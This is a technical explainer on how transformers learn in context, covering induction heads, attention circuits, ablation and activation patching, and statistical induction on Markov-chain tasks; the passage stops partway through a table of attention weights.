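# How transformers learn in context: the circuits behind it and what it means for weights to implement an algorithm

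## What is in-context learning, and which parts of a transformer could do it?

In-context learning is a trained neural network's ability to use the text it has just received to get better at a prediction or task, while its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed. The term became common through work on language models, which predict how a text continues, and most research on it concerns the transformer, the kind of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. If a user types a few English words, each followed by its French translation, and then one more English word, a large language model will usually supply the French for the last one. Whatever the model learned from the examples exists only in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while processing the prompt.

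Ordinary machine learning stores what it learns by changing the weights. In-context learning leaves the weights fixed, so they must already contain any procedure for learning from the examples. Researchers can look for that procedure directly because they can inspect every weight and activation of a network they have trained. They look for different things depending on which of two meanings of in-context learning they use.

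### Two senses of the term

In-context learning more commonly means few-shot learning, a sense that goes back to Brown and colleagues' work on the language model GPT-3. The prompt contains a handful of solved examples of a task, then an unsolved one, and researchers measure how often the model solves it.

The other sense comes from Kaplan and colleagues, who looked at how prediction error depends on position in a text. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position it gives a probability to every possible next token, and its loss there is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Loss falls as a text goes on, since later tokens have more context behind them. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, adopted this sense and turned it into a single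 number:

$$\text{in-context learning score} = L_{500} - L_{50}$$

where $L_n$ is the loss at the $n$th token, averaged over many texts. A model that profits from context has a negative score. If its loss were 2.4 at the 50th token and 2.0 at the 500th, the score would be −0.4, and the probability it typically gave to the right token would be about one and a half times as high at the later position. Olsson and colleagues admit that the two positions are somewhat arbitrary. Their models had a context of 512 tokens, so the 500th lies near the end, and by the 50th the language and the type of document are usually clear. They report that other choices left their conclusions unchanged.

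The sign can be confusing. Olsson and colleagues subtract in the opposite order at one point in the same paper. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, reverse the sign on purpose, so that higher means better, and call the quantity "token-loss difference".

Olsson and colleagues chose falling loss as their measure of in-context learning because it does not depend on a choice of tasks, and they expected it to correlate on average with few-shot ability. Yin and Steinhardt tested 12 language models, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, by disabling selected parts and measuring both quantities. The parts that mattered most for few-shot accuracy had little effect on the token-loss difference. Other parts, which copy earlier patterns in the text, showed the reverse in all but the smallest models, though the gap narrowed as the models grew. So an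 explanation of in-context learning in one sense does not necessarily explain it in the other, and much of the apparent disagreement in this literature comes from papers that measure different things.

The word "learning" is also disputable. A prompt full of translation pairs might teach a model something, or only indicate which of the model's existing abilities the user wants. Olsson and colleagues call the second possibility "locating" an ability. Neither measure can distinguish the two possibilities, because both show only that the context helped.

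### From tokens to predictions

A transformer first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding, which it looks up in a learned table $W_E$. It also needs information about each token's position in the sequence, which many models supply by adding a second vector. The result is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector that the network keeps and updates at each position. This vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

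The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In the usual design each layer has an attention part, made of several attention heads, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Each part takes the residual stream as input and adds its output back in. If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream when it enters layer $\ell$, then

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

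(This leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that complicates the algebra but doesn't change the explanation much.) After the last layer, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the vector at each position into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives the probabilities for the next token.

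Because every part only adds to the stream, the final vector is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of every head and MLP. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. Researchers say that a part "writes to" the stream when it adds a vector to it, and "reads from" the stream when it multiplies the stream's vector by a matrix.

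This anatomy already narrows down where in-context learning can happen. Take a transformer with no layers at all. It maps each token straight to logits through $W_U W_E$, so its prediction depends on the present token alone, and the best it can do is reproduce how often one token follows another in the training data: after "Barack", "Obama". Adding MLPs does not help. An MLP computes

$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2,$$

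where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, and it applies this to each position separately. It can transform what is at a position in complicated ways, but it has no access to any other position. Attention heads are the only parts of a standard transformer that move information from one token to another, so all in-context learning, in either sense, has to pass through them. MLPs may still do essential work on what the heads deliver.

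### What an attention head computes

At each position, a head takes a weighted average of information from that position and the ones before it. Let $x_i$ be the residual stream at position $i$. The head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. It compares the query at position $i$ with the key at each position $j$ up to $i$ and turns the comparisons into weights:

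$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)$$

Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors, often 64 or 128. The head then averages the values with these weights and adds the result, through a fourth matrix, to the stream at position $i$:

$$\text{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

Suppose there are three positions and the comparisons come out as 2, 0 and 0. Softmax turns these into weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so position $i$ receives information mostly from the first position. This is usually called "attending to" that position.

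Elhage and colleagues observed that the four matrices matter only in two pairs. The product $W_Q^\top W_K$, which they call the QK circuit, determines where the head attends, and $W_O W_V$, the OV circuit, determines what it adds once it has attended there. The two circuits can be separated. If you run a model made only of attention heads, record all its attention weights, and run it again with those weights frozen, the logits are a linear function of the input tokens.

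In a model with a single layer, both circuits become readable tables. Multiplying by the embedding and unembedding gives

$$W_E^\top W_Q^\top W_K W_E \quad\text{and}\quad W_U W_O W_V W_E,$$

each with one row and one column per vocabulary token. An entry in the QK table gives how strongly one token attends back to another. An entry in the OV table gives how much attending to a token raises the logit of each possible next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, each table has some 2.5 billion entries, so "readable" is relative. Still, the tables explain some odd behaviour. Elhage and colleagues point out that a single head which makes "mind" likelier after "keep … in", and "bay" likelier after "keep … at", must also favour "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The OV circuit attaches both endings to "keep", and the QK circuit has no say in which one comes out.

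Most of the heads in Elhage and colleagues' one-layer models simply attended to an earlier token and raised the probability of that same token coming next. The researchers classed 10 of 12 heads as copying heads, using a summary statistic they consider imperfect. They count copying as a primitive form of in-context learning because the prediction changes with the text. But such a head can copy a token only to places where training statistics make it a plausible successor. It doesn't use what followed the current token earlier in the text, which requires two heads in sequence.

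### How heads combine

A later head can use its query, key or value matrix to read what an earlier head added to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues call these three cases Q-, K- and V-composition. Wang and colleagues traced how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". *Talking Heads* (2024) uses their circuit to illustrate composition.

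One head attends from the second "John" back to the first and marks the second as a repetition. A head in a later layer includes that mark in its value and moves it to the end of the sentence. This is V-composition, because the earlier head has changed what the later one moves. At the end of the sentence, the mark enters the query of a third head, which copies a name into the prediction. The altered query steers that head's attention away from "John", so it copies "Mary". This is Q-composition, because the earlier head has changed where the later one attends.

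K-composition changes the keys, the other side of the match. If one head records at each word which word came just before it, a later head could search for "the word that followed *and*" and find "Mary", although nothing in the word "Mary" has to do with "and". The simplest form of the induction head, which predicts that what followed the current token earlier will follow it again, relies on K-composition.

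Q- and K-composition allow attention patterns that no single head could produce. V-composition is closer to chaining two heads together. If two heads each move information one place forward, the pair moves it two places, and the pair's attention pattern is the matrix product of their separate patterns. Elhage and colleagues call such pairs virtual attention heads. Their number grows with the square of the number of layers, and they could in principle carry out operations such as attending to the subject of the previous clause.

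Researchers can also estimate composition from the weights alone. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) describes a head as composing with an earlier one when its query, key or value matrix "reads in a subspace affected by a previous head". The usual score multiplies the earlier head's OV matrix by the later head's matrix and compares the size of the product with the sizes of the two factors. This score is easy to get wrong. A software bug distorted the composition diagram that Elhage and colleagues first published, and the corrected version kept the main connection but showed several others that the original had missed.

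### Why researchers use synthetic tasks

Much of what researchers know about these mechanisms comes from small transformers trained on artificial data. Artificial data is useful because researchers write the program that generates it, so they can work out the best possible prediction and compare the model's prediction with it. They can't do this for English, because nobody knows the true probability of the next word.

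For example, suppose each training sequence records the tosses of a new coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. After $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, the Bayes-optimal prediction, which makes full use of how the data arose, gives another head probability $(h+1)/(n+2)$. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, this is 0.667. A model that reported the observed frequency would output 0.700, and one that ignored the context would output 0.500, so the output is enough to tell these strategies apart.

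Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, apply the same idea to a richer task. They train a two-layer transformer on sequences from a fixed set of 10-state Markov chains, random processes in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present one. They then define four ideal predictors. Two estimate the next state from statistics of the current sequence, and two first infer which training chain produced the sequence and then use that chain's probabilities. They measure how far the model's output is from each predictor's to track how the model moves from one strategy to another during training.

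The drawback is that a toy task may not resemble language, and a model that solves it may not resemble a language model. The sentence about John and Mary shows how large the difference can be. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, reduced it to six-token sequences with a vocabulary of six names, and trained tiny attention-only transformers only on those sequences. With a single head, the model split its prediction evenly between the two names. With two heads in one layer, it was always right. One head promoted both names, the second promoted the correct name and suppressed the wrong one, and the sum gave the answer. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small instead uses a chain of several types of head spread over many layers.

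Adhikari thinks this suggests that circuits in large models may be more complicated than the task requires, because those models have to do many other things at once. That may be so, but the toy version is also much easier. It has two rigid templates and only 60 possible sequences, and every training batch contained all 60, so the model got its perfect score on sequences it had already seen. The experiment does show that two transformers can reach the same answers by different routes, and that finding one of those routes in a toy model is weak evidence that it exists in a language model.

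Some studies simplify the network as well. Elhage and colleagues left out MLPs, which they estimate make up two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Results also depend on model size. Two types of head contributed about equally to few-shot accuracy in the smallest model that Yin and Steinhardt studied, but not in the larger ones.

### Removing parts and swapping activations

Researchers can test whether a part of a network contributes to a behaviour by disabling it and seeing what the model loses, a method called ablation. The simplest version sets the part's output to zero, but later layers may never have received that value in training, so the damage can come from the unusual input rather than the missing information. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) compares zero ablation with several alternatives. Mean ablation, which Yin and Steinhardt prefer because it avoids this problem, substitutes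 the part's average output over many inputs. Resample ablation substitutes the part's output on some other input and averages the effects over many such replacements. With any of these methods, a part will seem to do nothing if other parts can make up for its loss. *The Hydra Effect* studies this kind of self-repair in language models.

Activation patching is more targeted. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as the John and Mary sentence and a version in which Mary gives the drink, so that the answer changes from "Mary" to "John". Then she copies one activation from one run into the other and lets the rest of the computation proceed. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the effect of a set of parts $S$ as

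$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big),$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's output on prompt $x$, $\tilde h_S$ is the borrowed activation and $M$ is some measure of the output, often the difference between the logits of the two candidate answers. Since the two prompts share almost everything, the swap changes only what distinguishes them, here which name occurs twice. The direction of the copy matters. Call the original prompt clean and the altered one corrupted. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), copying from clean into corrupted tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying from corrupted into clean tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. An activation can pass one test and fail the other. The choice of measure matters as well, because probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold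 and hide them elsewhere. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that changes in the measure, or in how one corrupts the prompt, can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

Researchers use these tools to search for circuits, sets of connected parts that together produce a behaviour. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and typically accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the behaviour.

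### Three kinds of claim

Papers on in-context learning often conclude that transformers carry out some particular algorithm, and the evidence behind that sentence varies a great deal.

A construction result is a proof that some setting of the weights would carry out the algorithm, but training may never arrive at those weights. Virtual attention heads are a small example of the gap between what the architecture can do and what a trained model does. The algebra guarantees that they are possible, but Elhage and colleagues found that they contributed little in one two-layer model.

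A behavioural match is a finding that a trained model's outputs agree with those of the algorithm. It concerns a real model, and on synthetic tasks it can be very precise, as with the coin. But different algorithms can give the same outputs. Gibson and colleagues studied a simplified version of one of their circuits and concluded that transformers could in principle reach the optimal prediction for unfamiliar Markov chains by two distinct mechanisms. The outputs of any model that reached this prediction would therefore match both mechanisms.

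Causal evidence shows that changing a model's internal parts changes its output in the way the algorithm predicts. Gibson and colleagues also looked for this kind of evidence. They replaced the vector on one connection at a time with its average and kept the connections where this changed the prediction. Models restricted to slightly modified versions of the resulting circuits retained much of their performance. Such evidence is much harder to get in large models. Olsson and colleagues rate their own evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but as medium and only correlational for large ones.

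Researchers say that a network "implements" an algorithm when they have any of these kinds of evidence. The word has a stricter meaning based on causal abstraction, which relates interventions on a network to matching interventions on a simpler algorithm. Without that definition, the strength of the claim depends on which kind of evidence supports it.

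## How does an induction head work?

If the numbers in the sequence 7 4 9 7 are arbitrary, the only clue to the next one is that 4 followed the earlier 7, so the best guess is 4. An induction head makes this kind of guess for any tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. Elhage and colleagues discovered these heads in two-layer transformers without MLPs. The name is an analogy with inductive reasoning, since what followed a token once may well follow it again. The simplest form of the mechanism needs two heads, one in each of two layers.

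### Two heads on four tokens

The head in the first layer is a previous-token head. At each position, it attends to the position just before and writes a copy of that position's token into the residual stream. The copy occupies different directions in the stream from the current position's own token, so later layers can read the two separately. After the first layer, the stream at the 4 encodes both that the current token is a 4 and that the previous token was a 7.

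A head can find the previous position from position vectors alone. Many models use sinusoidal vectors, which encode position $p$ as pairs of numbers such as $(\sin \omega p, \cos \omega p)$. Moving forward one position rotates each pair by a fixed angle. The QK circuit can contain that rotation, so the query at one position best matches the key one position back.

The induction head is in the second layer. At the last 7, its query comes from the token 7 and its keys come from the marks. Only the mark at the 4 matches, so the head attends there, and its OV circuit copies the 4 itself to the output. In this table's made-up numbers, a match adds 5 to the score and everything else adds nothing.

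| Position | Token | Mark left by the previous-token head | Score from the last 7 | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | none | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 4 | preceded by 7 | 5 | 0.980 |
| 3 | 9 | preceded by 4 | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | 7 | preceded by 9 | 0 | 0.007 |

Suppose the OV circuit raises the logit of each token by 5 times the attention weight on it. The logit of 4 then goes up by 4.9, and the others barely change. If the vocabulary is the ten digits and nothing else affects the output, the model gives 4 a probability of about 0.94.

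Attention weights always sum to one, so the head has to attend somewhere even when the current token has not occurred before. Elhage and colleagues found that it then attends to a special token at the start of the text and adds almost nothing to the output. If the current token has occurred several times, the head can spread its attention over all the matches, which is how some heads predict from how often each token has followed the current one.

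### The same steps as matrix products

Let $t_j$ be the one-hot vector for the token at position $j$, with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. Mark the previous-token head's matrices with a superscript $p$ and leave the induction head's plain. If the previous-token head attends entirely to the position before, and the other first-layer heads and the position vectors are left out, the stream after the first layer is

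$$x_j = W_E t_j + W_O^{p} W_V^{p} W_E\, t_{j-1}.$$

The induction head's score for attending from position $i$ to position $j$ is $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j$ (up to the constant $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$). Both $x_i$ and $x_j$ have two parts, so this expands into four terms. The one that does the work takes the current token from the query side and the mark from the key side:

$$t_i^\top M\, t_{j-1}, \qquad M = W_E^\top W_Q^\top W_K W_O^{p} W_V^{p} W_E.$$

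$M$ is a table with one row and one column per vocabulary token. The row is the current token, and the column is the token *before* the one being scored. In the sequence 7 4 9 7, where the last 7 is the current token, the score of the 4 is in row 7, column 7, the score of the 9 is in row 7, column 4, and the last 7's score for itself is in row 7, column 9. If the diagonal entries are large and the rest are small, the head finds the right position for every token in the vocabulary.

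The ordinary QK table, $W_E^\top W_Q^\top W_K W_E$, is another of the four terms. It compares the current token with the attended token itself. An ideal induction head doesn't use this comparison, because the attended token's identity is what the head has to output and doesn't help determine where to attend.

The head adds $\sum_j A_{ij}\, C\, t_j$ to the logits at position $i$, where $C = W_U W_O W_V W_E$ is the OV table. If $C$ has a large diagonal, the head copies the tokens it attends to by raising their logits. An induction head needs one matching table and one copying table, and researchers can compute both from the weights without running the model.

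### Why one layer is not enough

In a one-layer model, the keys come straight from the embeddings, so the score between two tokens can depend only on those tokens and their positions. In the sequences 7 4 9 7 and 3 4 9 7, the 4 and the last 7 are in the same places, so the score between them is the same, although the 4 follows a 7 only in the first. No setting of the head's weights can make it score the 4 higher when a 7 comes before it. Olsson and colleagues explain that induction therefore needs information that an earlier head has written.

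One-layer models can partly imitate induction by storing associations. Elhage and colleagues describe the heads in these models as tables of skip-trigrams, rules of the form "A … B, then C" in which attending from B back to A raises the probability of C. Some of these rules look like induction. For example, a tokenizer often treats " Ralph" with a leading space as one token but splits "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph into "R" and "alph". Certain one-layer heads attend from "R" back to an earlier " Ralph" and predict "alph". But this rule is stored in the weights specifically for Ralph, so it doesn't help with names the model has no rule for.

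The argument from the 3 4 9 7 example is about a single head's score, so it doesn't strictly prove that a one-layer model can't do induction. Since attention weights sum to one, a head that attends more to position 1 when it holds a 7 must attend less to position 2, and other heads could in principle use the difference. This takes separate heads for each distance between the two 7s, so the number of heads needed soon becomes large. The ordinary one-layer models that Olsson and colleagues trained never formed induction heads.

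### Reading the circuit off the weights

Elhage and colleagues measured which second-layer heads read from which first-layer heads. In their first analysis of one two-layer model, a single first-layer head fed several second-layer heads through their keys. That head attended mostly to the previous token, with a little attention to the present token and the one two places back. Because of a software bug, this analysis measured how much a later head's query drew on the same directions that the earlier head wrote to, which is close to a test for induction and filtered out other kinds of composition. After the correction, two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens. The trained circuit in this small model was therefore somewhat larger than the two-head minimum.

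To check that the heads copy, the researchers looked at the eigenvalues of the OV table $C$. An eigenvector of $C$ is a combination of tokens $v$ for which $Cv = \lambda v$, and $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. A positive $\lambda$ means that attending to this combination raises the logits of the same combination. This is copying in a loose sense, because the combination might be all plural words, or all spellings of one name. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, so a head whose eigenvalues are nearly all positive is unlikely to have arisen by chance. The calculation takes little compute, even though $C$ has about 50,000 rows, because the head passes everything through a vector of about 64 numbers. Reordering the product gives a 64 × 64 matrix with the same nonzero eigenvalues.

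The test can mislead, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge. Consider a vocabulary of two tokens and the OV table

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2.5 \\ -1.5 & -1 \end{pmatrix},$$

where each column gives the effect of attending to one token. The eigenvalues are 1.5 and 0.5, both positive. But attending to the second token lowers its own logit by 1 and raises the other token's by 2.5. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, so positive ones guarantee copying only on average. Elhage and colleagues also examined the largest entries of the tables by eye and found that these agreed with the test.

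They ran the same test on the matching table $M$. Unlike the other heads, every induction head had strongly positive eigenvalues in both tables. The argument isn't circular, because the researchers had picked these heads for their strong composition with the previous-token head, which could also have produced a table with negative eigenvalues or no bias toward either sign.

When the model was run on random tokens repeated three times, its induction heads still attended to the token that came after an earlier copy of the current one. Knowing which words usually go together doesn't help with random tokens.

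Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested this account quantitatively in a replication note published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. Adam Scherlis and his co-workers trained two-layer attention-only models, replaced a head's attention scores with idealised ones, and measured how much of the increase in loss from ablating the head this reversed. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99 per cent of the loss for the previous-token head. For the induction head, a rule that attended to exact matches of the current token, and otherwise to the first token, recovered about 65 per cent. Letting the rule also match two preceding tokens added another 10 points. The textbook description therefore accounts for almost all of the previous-token head's effect on loss, but only about two-thirds of the induction head's.

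### A definition by behaviour

Weight analysis of this kind gets much harder in large models with MLPs. Olsson and colleagues therefore chose to define induction heads by what they do on a sequence of random tokens that repeats. A head counts if it has two properties:

- *Prefix matching*: it attends back to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token, or of the last few tokens.
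- *Copying*: its output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

Random tokens matter here because, on ordinary text, a simple copying head can look like an induction head by attending to any earlier word that would plausibly come next. The definition requires both prefix matching and copying because a head can do one without the other. In models of more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that matched prefixes well but lowered the logit of the token they attended to. Real heads meet the definition only to a degree. The prefix-matching score is the average share of attention that a head gives to the token induction would pick, and it can take any value between 0 and 1.

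Nothing in the definition mentions a previous-token head, and a head can satisfy it without one. Olsson and colleagues built such a case on purpose. They changed the architecture so that each head's key blends the key of the present token with that of the token before it:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\, k_{j-1},$$

where $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns. When it is close to 0, the key at the 4 comes from the 7, and a single head can do the whole job. One-layer models with this change showed the sharp improvement in in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models lack.

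A head that does no matching can also pass the test if the random block always has the same length. With a 25-token block, the token that induction would pick is always 24 places back, so a head that always attends 24 places back gets a perfect prefix-matching score. If it also copies the token it attends to, it passes the whole test. Varying the block length rules this out. A high score on the behavioural test is good evidence that a head does induction on that kind of sequence, but finding out how it does so requires analysing the weights or intervening on the earlier heads.

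### When the query carries the earlier head's output

Olsson and colleagues found evidence in GPT-2 of a different mechanism that meets the same behavioural definition. They call it pointer arithmetic, and it relies on Q-composition. In the sequence 7 4 9 7, a first-layer head at the last 7 attends to the first 7, at position 1, and copies its *position* vector into the stream at the last 7. The induction head's query matrix then rotates this vector forward one place, from position 1 to position 2, so the head attends to whatever token is at position 2. Here that is the 4, which the head copies as before.

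In the pointer version, the keys are plain position vectors, so no token needs a mark recording its predecessor. We could tell the two mechanisms apart by intervening on the model. Erasing the mark at the 4 would stop the first kind of induction head but not the pointer version. Erasing what first-layer heads write at the last 7 would stop the pointer version but have little effect on the first kind, whose query needs only the token 7.

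Pointer arithmetic works only if heads can move position vectors from one token to another. *Induction heads—illustrated*, a walkthrough of the circuit, points out that some architectures prevent this by adding position information only to the queries and keys, so OV circuits can't read it. Elhage and colleagues analysed models of this type, which helps explain why they found only the version with shifted keys. The walkthrough adds that a transformer might rebuild position information and then use pointer arithmetic, but that nobody had yet seen this happen.

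### Matching without a vocabulary

The tables $M$ and $C$ assume a fixed vocabulary, and a small vocabulary gives a model the chance to memorise particular matches instead of learning a general rule. Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, removed the vocabulary. Each "token" in their task is a fresh vector of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The last vector in the sequence, the query $e$, is a noisy, transformed copy of one earlier vector at a hidden position $t_0$:

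$$e = C_{\text{m}}\, e_{t_0} + \xi, \qquad v = W e_{t_0+1} + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\xi$ and $\varepsilon$ are noise, $C_{\text{m}}$ and $W$ are fixed matrices, and the model must predict $v$, a transformed version of the vector *after* the match. In the default set-up, $C_{\text{m}}$ multiplies the vector by about 0.69. The matched vector has the same distribution as all the others, so only its correlation with the query distinguishes it. The vector after it is independent of it, so the model can't memorise which vector follows which.

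Gonon and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer built like the language model Llama 3, with 8 context vectors of 16 numbers each. The error stayed flat at first, then fell sharply and levelled off. The first-layer heads' previous-token score and the second-layer heads' induction score stayed near chance during the first plateau and rose close to 1, their maximum, just as the error fell. Similar heads appeared in models with 2 to 32 layers, with contexts of up to 1,024 vectors, and with the GPT-2 architecture, whenever the model solved the task. State-space models and other designs without attention did much worse for similar budgets.

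These scores measure where the heads attend, and their only link to the drop in error is that the two changes happen at the same time. A transfer experiment better supports the idea that the model learned a general procedure. The researchers froze everything in a trained model except its input and output layers, which they retrained on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. The model learned the new task quickly, so its attention layers had not specialised in normally distributed numbers. But Omniglot problems have the same match-and-copy structure, so the experiment doesn't show whether those layers would work on tasks without it.

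### Copying in both directions

In an ordinary language model, induction runs from past to future because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. In a masked diffusion language model, every position can attend to positions on both sides. The model starts from a text in which some or all tokens are replaced by a mask token, and fills them in over several rounds. In *Induction in Both Directions*, Catruna and Radoi (2026) trained attention-only masked diffusion models with one, two and three layers on web text, alongside ordinary models of the same size.

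The task resembles filling in the masked token ▢ in 7 4 9 2 7 ▢ 9. An ordinary induction head builds its query from the current token, but every masked position has the same embedding, so the query has nothing to match. The models instead used the mask's neighbours, a 7 on the left and a 9 on the right. In the first layer, a previous-token head and a next-token head write each position's neighbours into the residual stream. Induction heads in the second layer then match the mask's neighbours with those of the 4, which is the answer. The first-layer heads supply both the query and the key, so the circuit uses both Q-composition and K-composition. The match depends only on neighbours, so it works equally well when the answer lies to the right of the mask.

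Catruna and Radoi measured induction on sequences of 256 random tokens followed by the same 256 again. The score is the gain in the log-probability of the correct token compared with a sequence that doesn't repeat. One-layer models scored near zero. Two-layer diffusion models gained 4.13 nats when the answer lay in the first copy and 4.07 when it lay in the second, so repetition typically made the right token about sixty times as likely. For the circuit analysis, they converted the models to versions without layer normalisation, whose scores differ slightly. They then mean-ablated each head in turn, using averages from sequences without a repeat.

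| Three models at each depth | Score, answer in first copy (nats) | Drop without the previous-token head | Drop without the next-token head | Induction heads in the second layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers | 3.54–3.88 | 2.07–2.47 | 1.62–2.11 | 4 |
| Three layers | 4.51–4.73 | 3.00–3.30 | 2.16–3.30 | 4 or 5 |

In all six models the two drops add up to more than the whole score, so they can't be the heads' separate contributions. Both heads feed the same copying step, and removing either one damages it. To separate their effects, Catruna and Radoi wrote prompts in which the left neighbour supported one answer and the right neighbour another. The models gave the two answers nearly equal probability. Removing the previous-token head shifted the prediction towards the right neighbour's answer, and removing the next-token head shifted it towards the left neighbour's. These shifts are better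 evidence for the mechanism than the size of the drops, because the mechanism predicts the direction of each shift.

Another of their tests rules out the possibility that the head just attends a fixed distance away. They kept the answer in the other copy but changed how many of its neighbours matched those of the mask. The score was 0.03 nats with no matching neighbours, 2.28 with one match on each side and 4.29 with two on each side. Longer matches added almost nothing. The gain from the second pair shows that the circuit includes more than two first-layer heads. Weaker heads that attend two places away also contribute, and removing one of them lowered the score by 0.4 to 0.7 nats.

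The weights support the same account, though not perfectly. In every induction head that Catruna and Radoi selected, the largest part of the attention score came from matching a neighbour's mark at the mask with the same kind of mark at the source. Copying was less exact. In the one head they checked against the full vocabulary, attending to a token made its logit the highest for only about one in five source tokens.

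Diffusion models do better at this task because they can see both sides of the gap. When Catruna and Radoi hid the right-hand neighbours, leaving a two-layer diffusion model with only the local context an ordinary model has, it scored 2.23 nats, compared with 3.46 for the ordinary model. With neighbours visible on both sides, it scored 4.39. These results come from small models without MLPs, tested on random tokens, and Catruna and Radoi leave open whether larger diffusion models use the same circuit on natural text.

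## How do attention heads predict from counts in the context?

When the current token has occurred several times and different tokens followed it, the best prediction depends on how often each one did. Researchers study this kind of prediction with Markov chains. A chain on two tokens, a and b, has a transition matrix with two rows, one giving the probabilities for what follows an a and one for what follows a b. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, introduced a task in which every training sequence comes from a new, randomly drawn matrix. The model can't store the probabilities in its weights, so it has to estimate them as it reads. (With a fixed set of matrices, it could instead recognise which chain it is reading.)

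Take the sequence a b a a b a. Four of the six tokens are a, so overall frequencies favour another a. This is the unigram estimate. But the last token is an a, and the three earlier a's were followed by b, a and b. Counting only those gives b a probability of 2/3, the bigram estimate. Three observations are few, and it is usually better to add one to each count:

$$\hat P(j \mid i) = \frac{c_{ij} + 1}{N_i + |V|}$$

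Here $c_{ij}$ is the number of times token $j$ followed token $i$, $N_i$ is the number of times any token followed $i$, and $|V|$ is the number of different tokens. For b after a, this is (2 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 3/5. The rule is the same as for the coin of unknown bias, applied to one row of the matrix.

The add-one estimate is Bayes-optimal if each row of the matrix is an independent draw from the uniform Dirichlet distribution, which makes every list of probabilities that adds up to one equally likely. The first token must also carry no information about the matrix. Edelman and colleagues' data met only the first condition, because they drew the first token from the chain's long-run frequencies. A first token of a is therefore slight evidence that a is common, and the exact probability of b after a b a a b a is about 0.57. The difference from the add-one estimate becomes negligible as the context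 grows.

### Averaging over all the matches

An induction head can compute the 2/3 without any extra mechanism. At the last a, its query matches every token that the previous-token head has marked as "preceded by a". These are b, a and b, at positions 2, 4 and 5. Their scores are equal, so softmax gives each a third of the attention, and the OV circuit adds up a third of each token, giving b 2/3. Edelman and colleagues call heads that do this statistical induction heads.

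Edelman and colleagues also prove by construction that an attention-only transformer with two layers and one head per layer can represent the bigram estimate to any accuracy, if the match scores are large enough. However, the head outputs probabilities, while the transformer's final softmax takes logits. They suggest a linear rescaling, which they say comes close to the Bayes-optimal loss in practice. With a two-token vocabulary, for example, doubling the head's output before the softmax turns a probability of 0.667 into 0.661, which is almost right, but turns 1 into 0.88.

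That distortion pulls extreme estimates towards one half, which smooths them a little. It can't replace add-one smoothing, because the pull is as strong after 200 observations as after 2. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) shows two ways attention itself can provide smoothing that weakens as the counts grow.

One way uses the special token at the start of the text, which induction heads attend to when they have no match. If attending to this token adds an equal amount for every token in the vocabulary, and it gets as much attention as two matches, the head's output is the add-one estimate for a vocabulary of two tokens. The other way is to weaken the matching, so that tokens that don't match also get some attention. The table gives the attention weights from the last "a" in each case. In the last column, a match gets six times as much weight as a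 non-match, and the first token gets no attention because it has no predecessor.

| Position | Token | Preceded by | Strong matches only | Strong matches and start token | Weak matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | – | – | – | 0.40 | – |
| 1 | a | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | b | a | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 3 | a | b | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 4 | a | a | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
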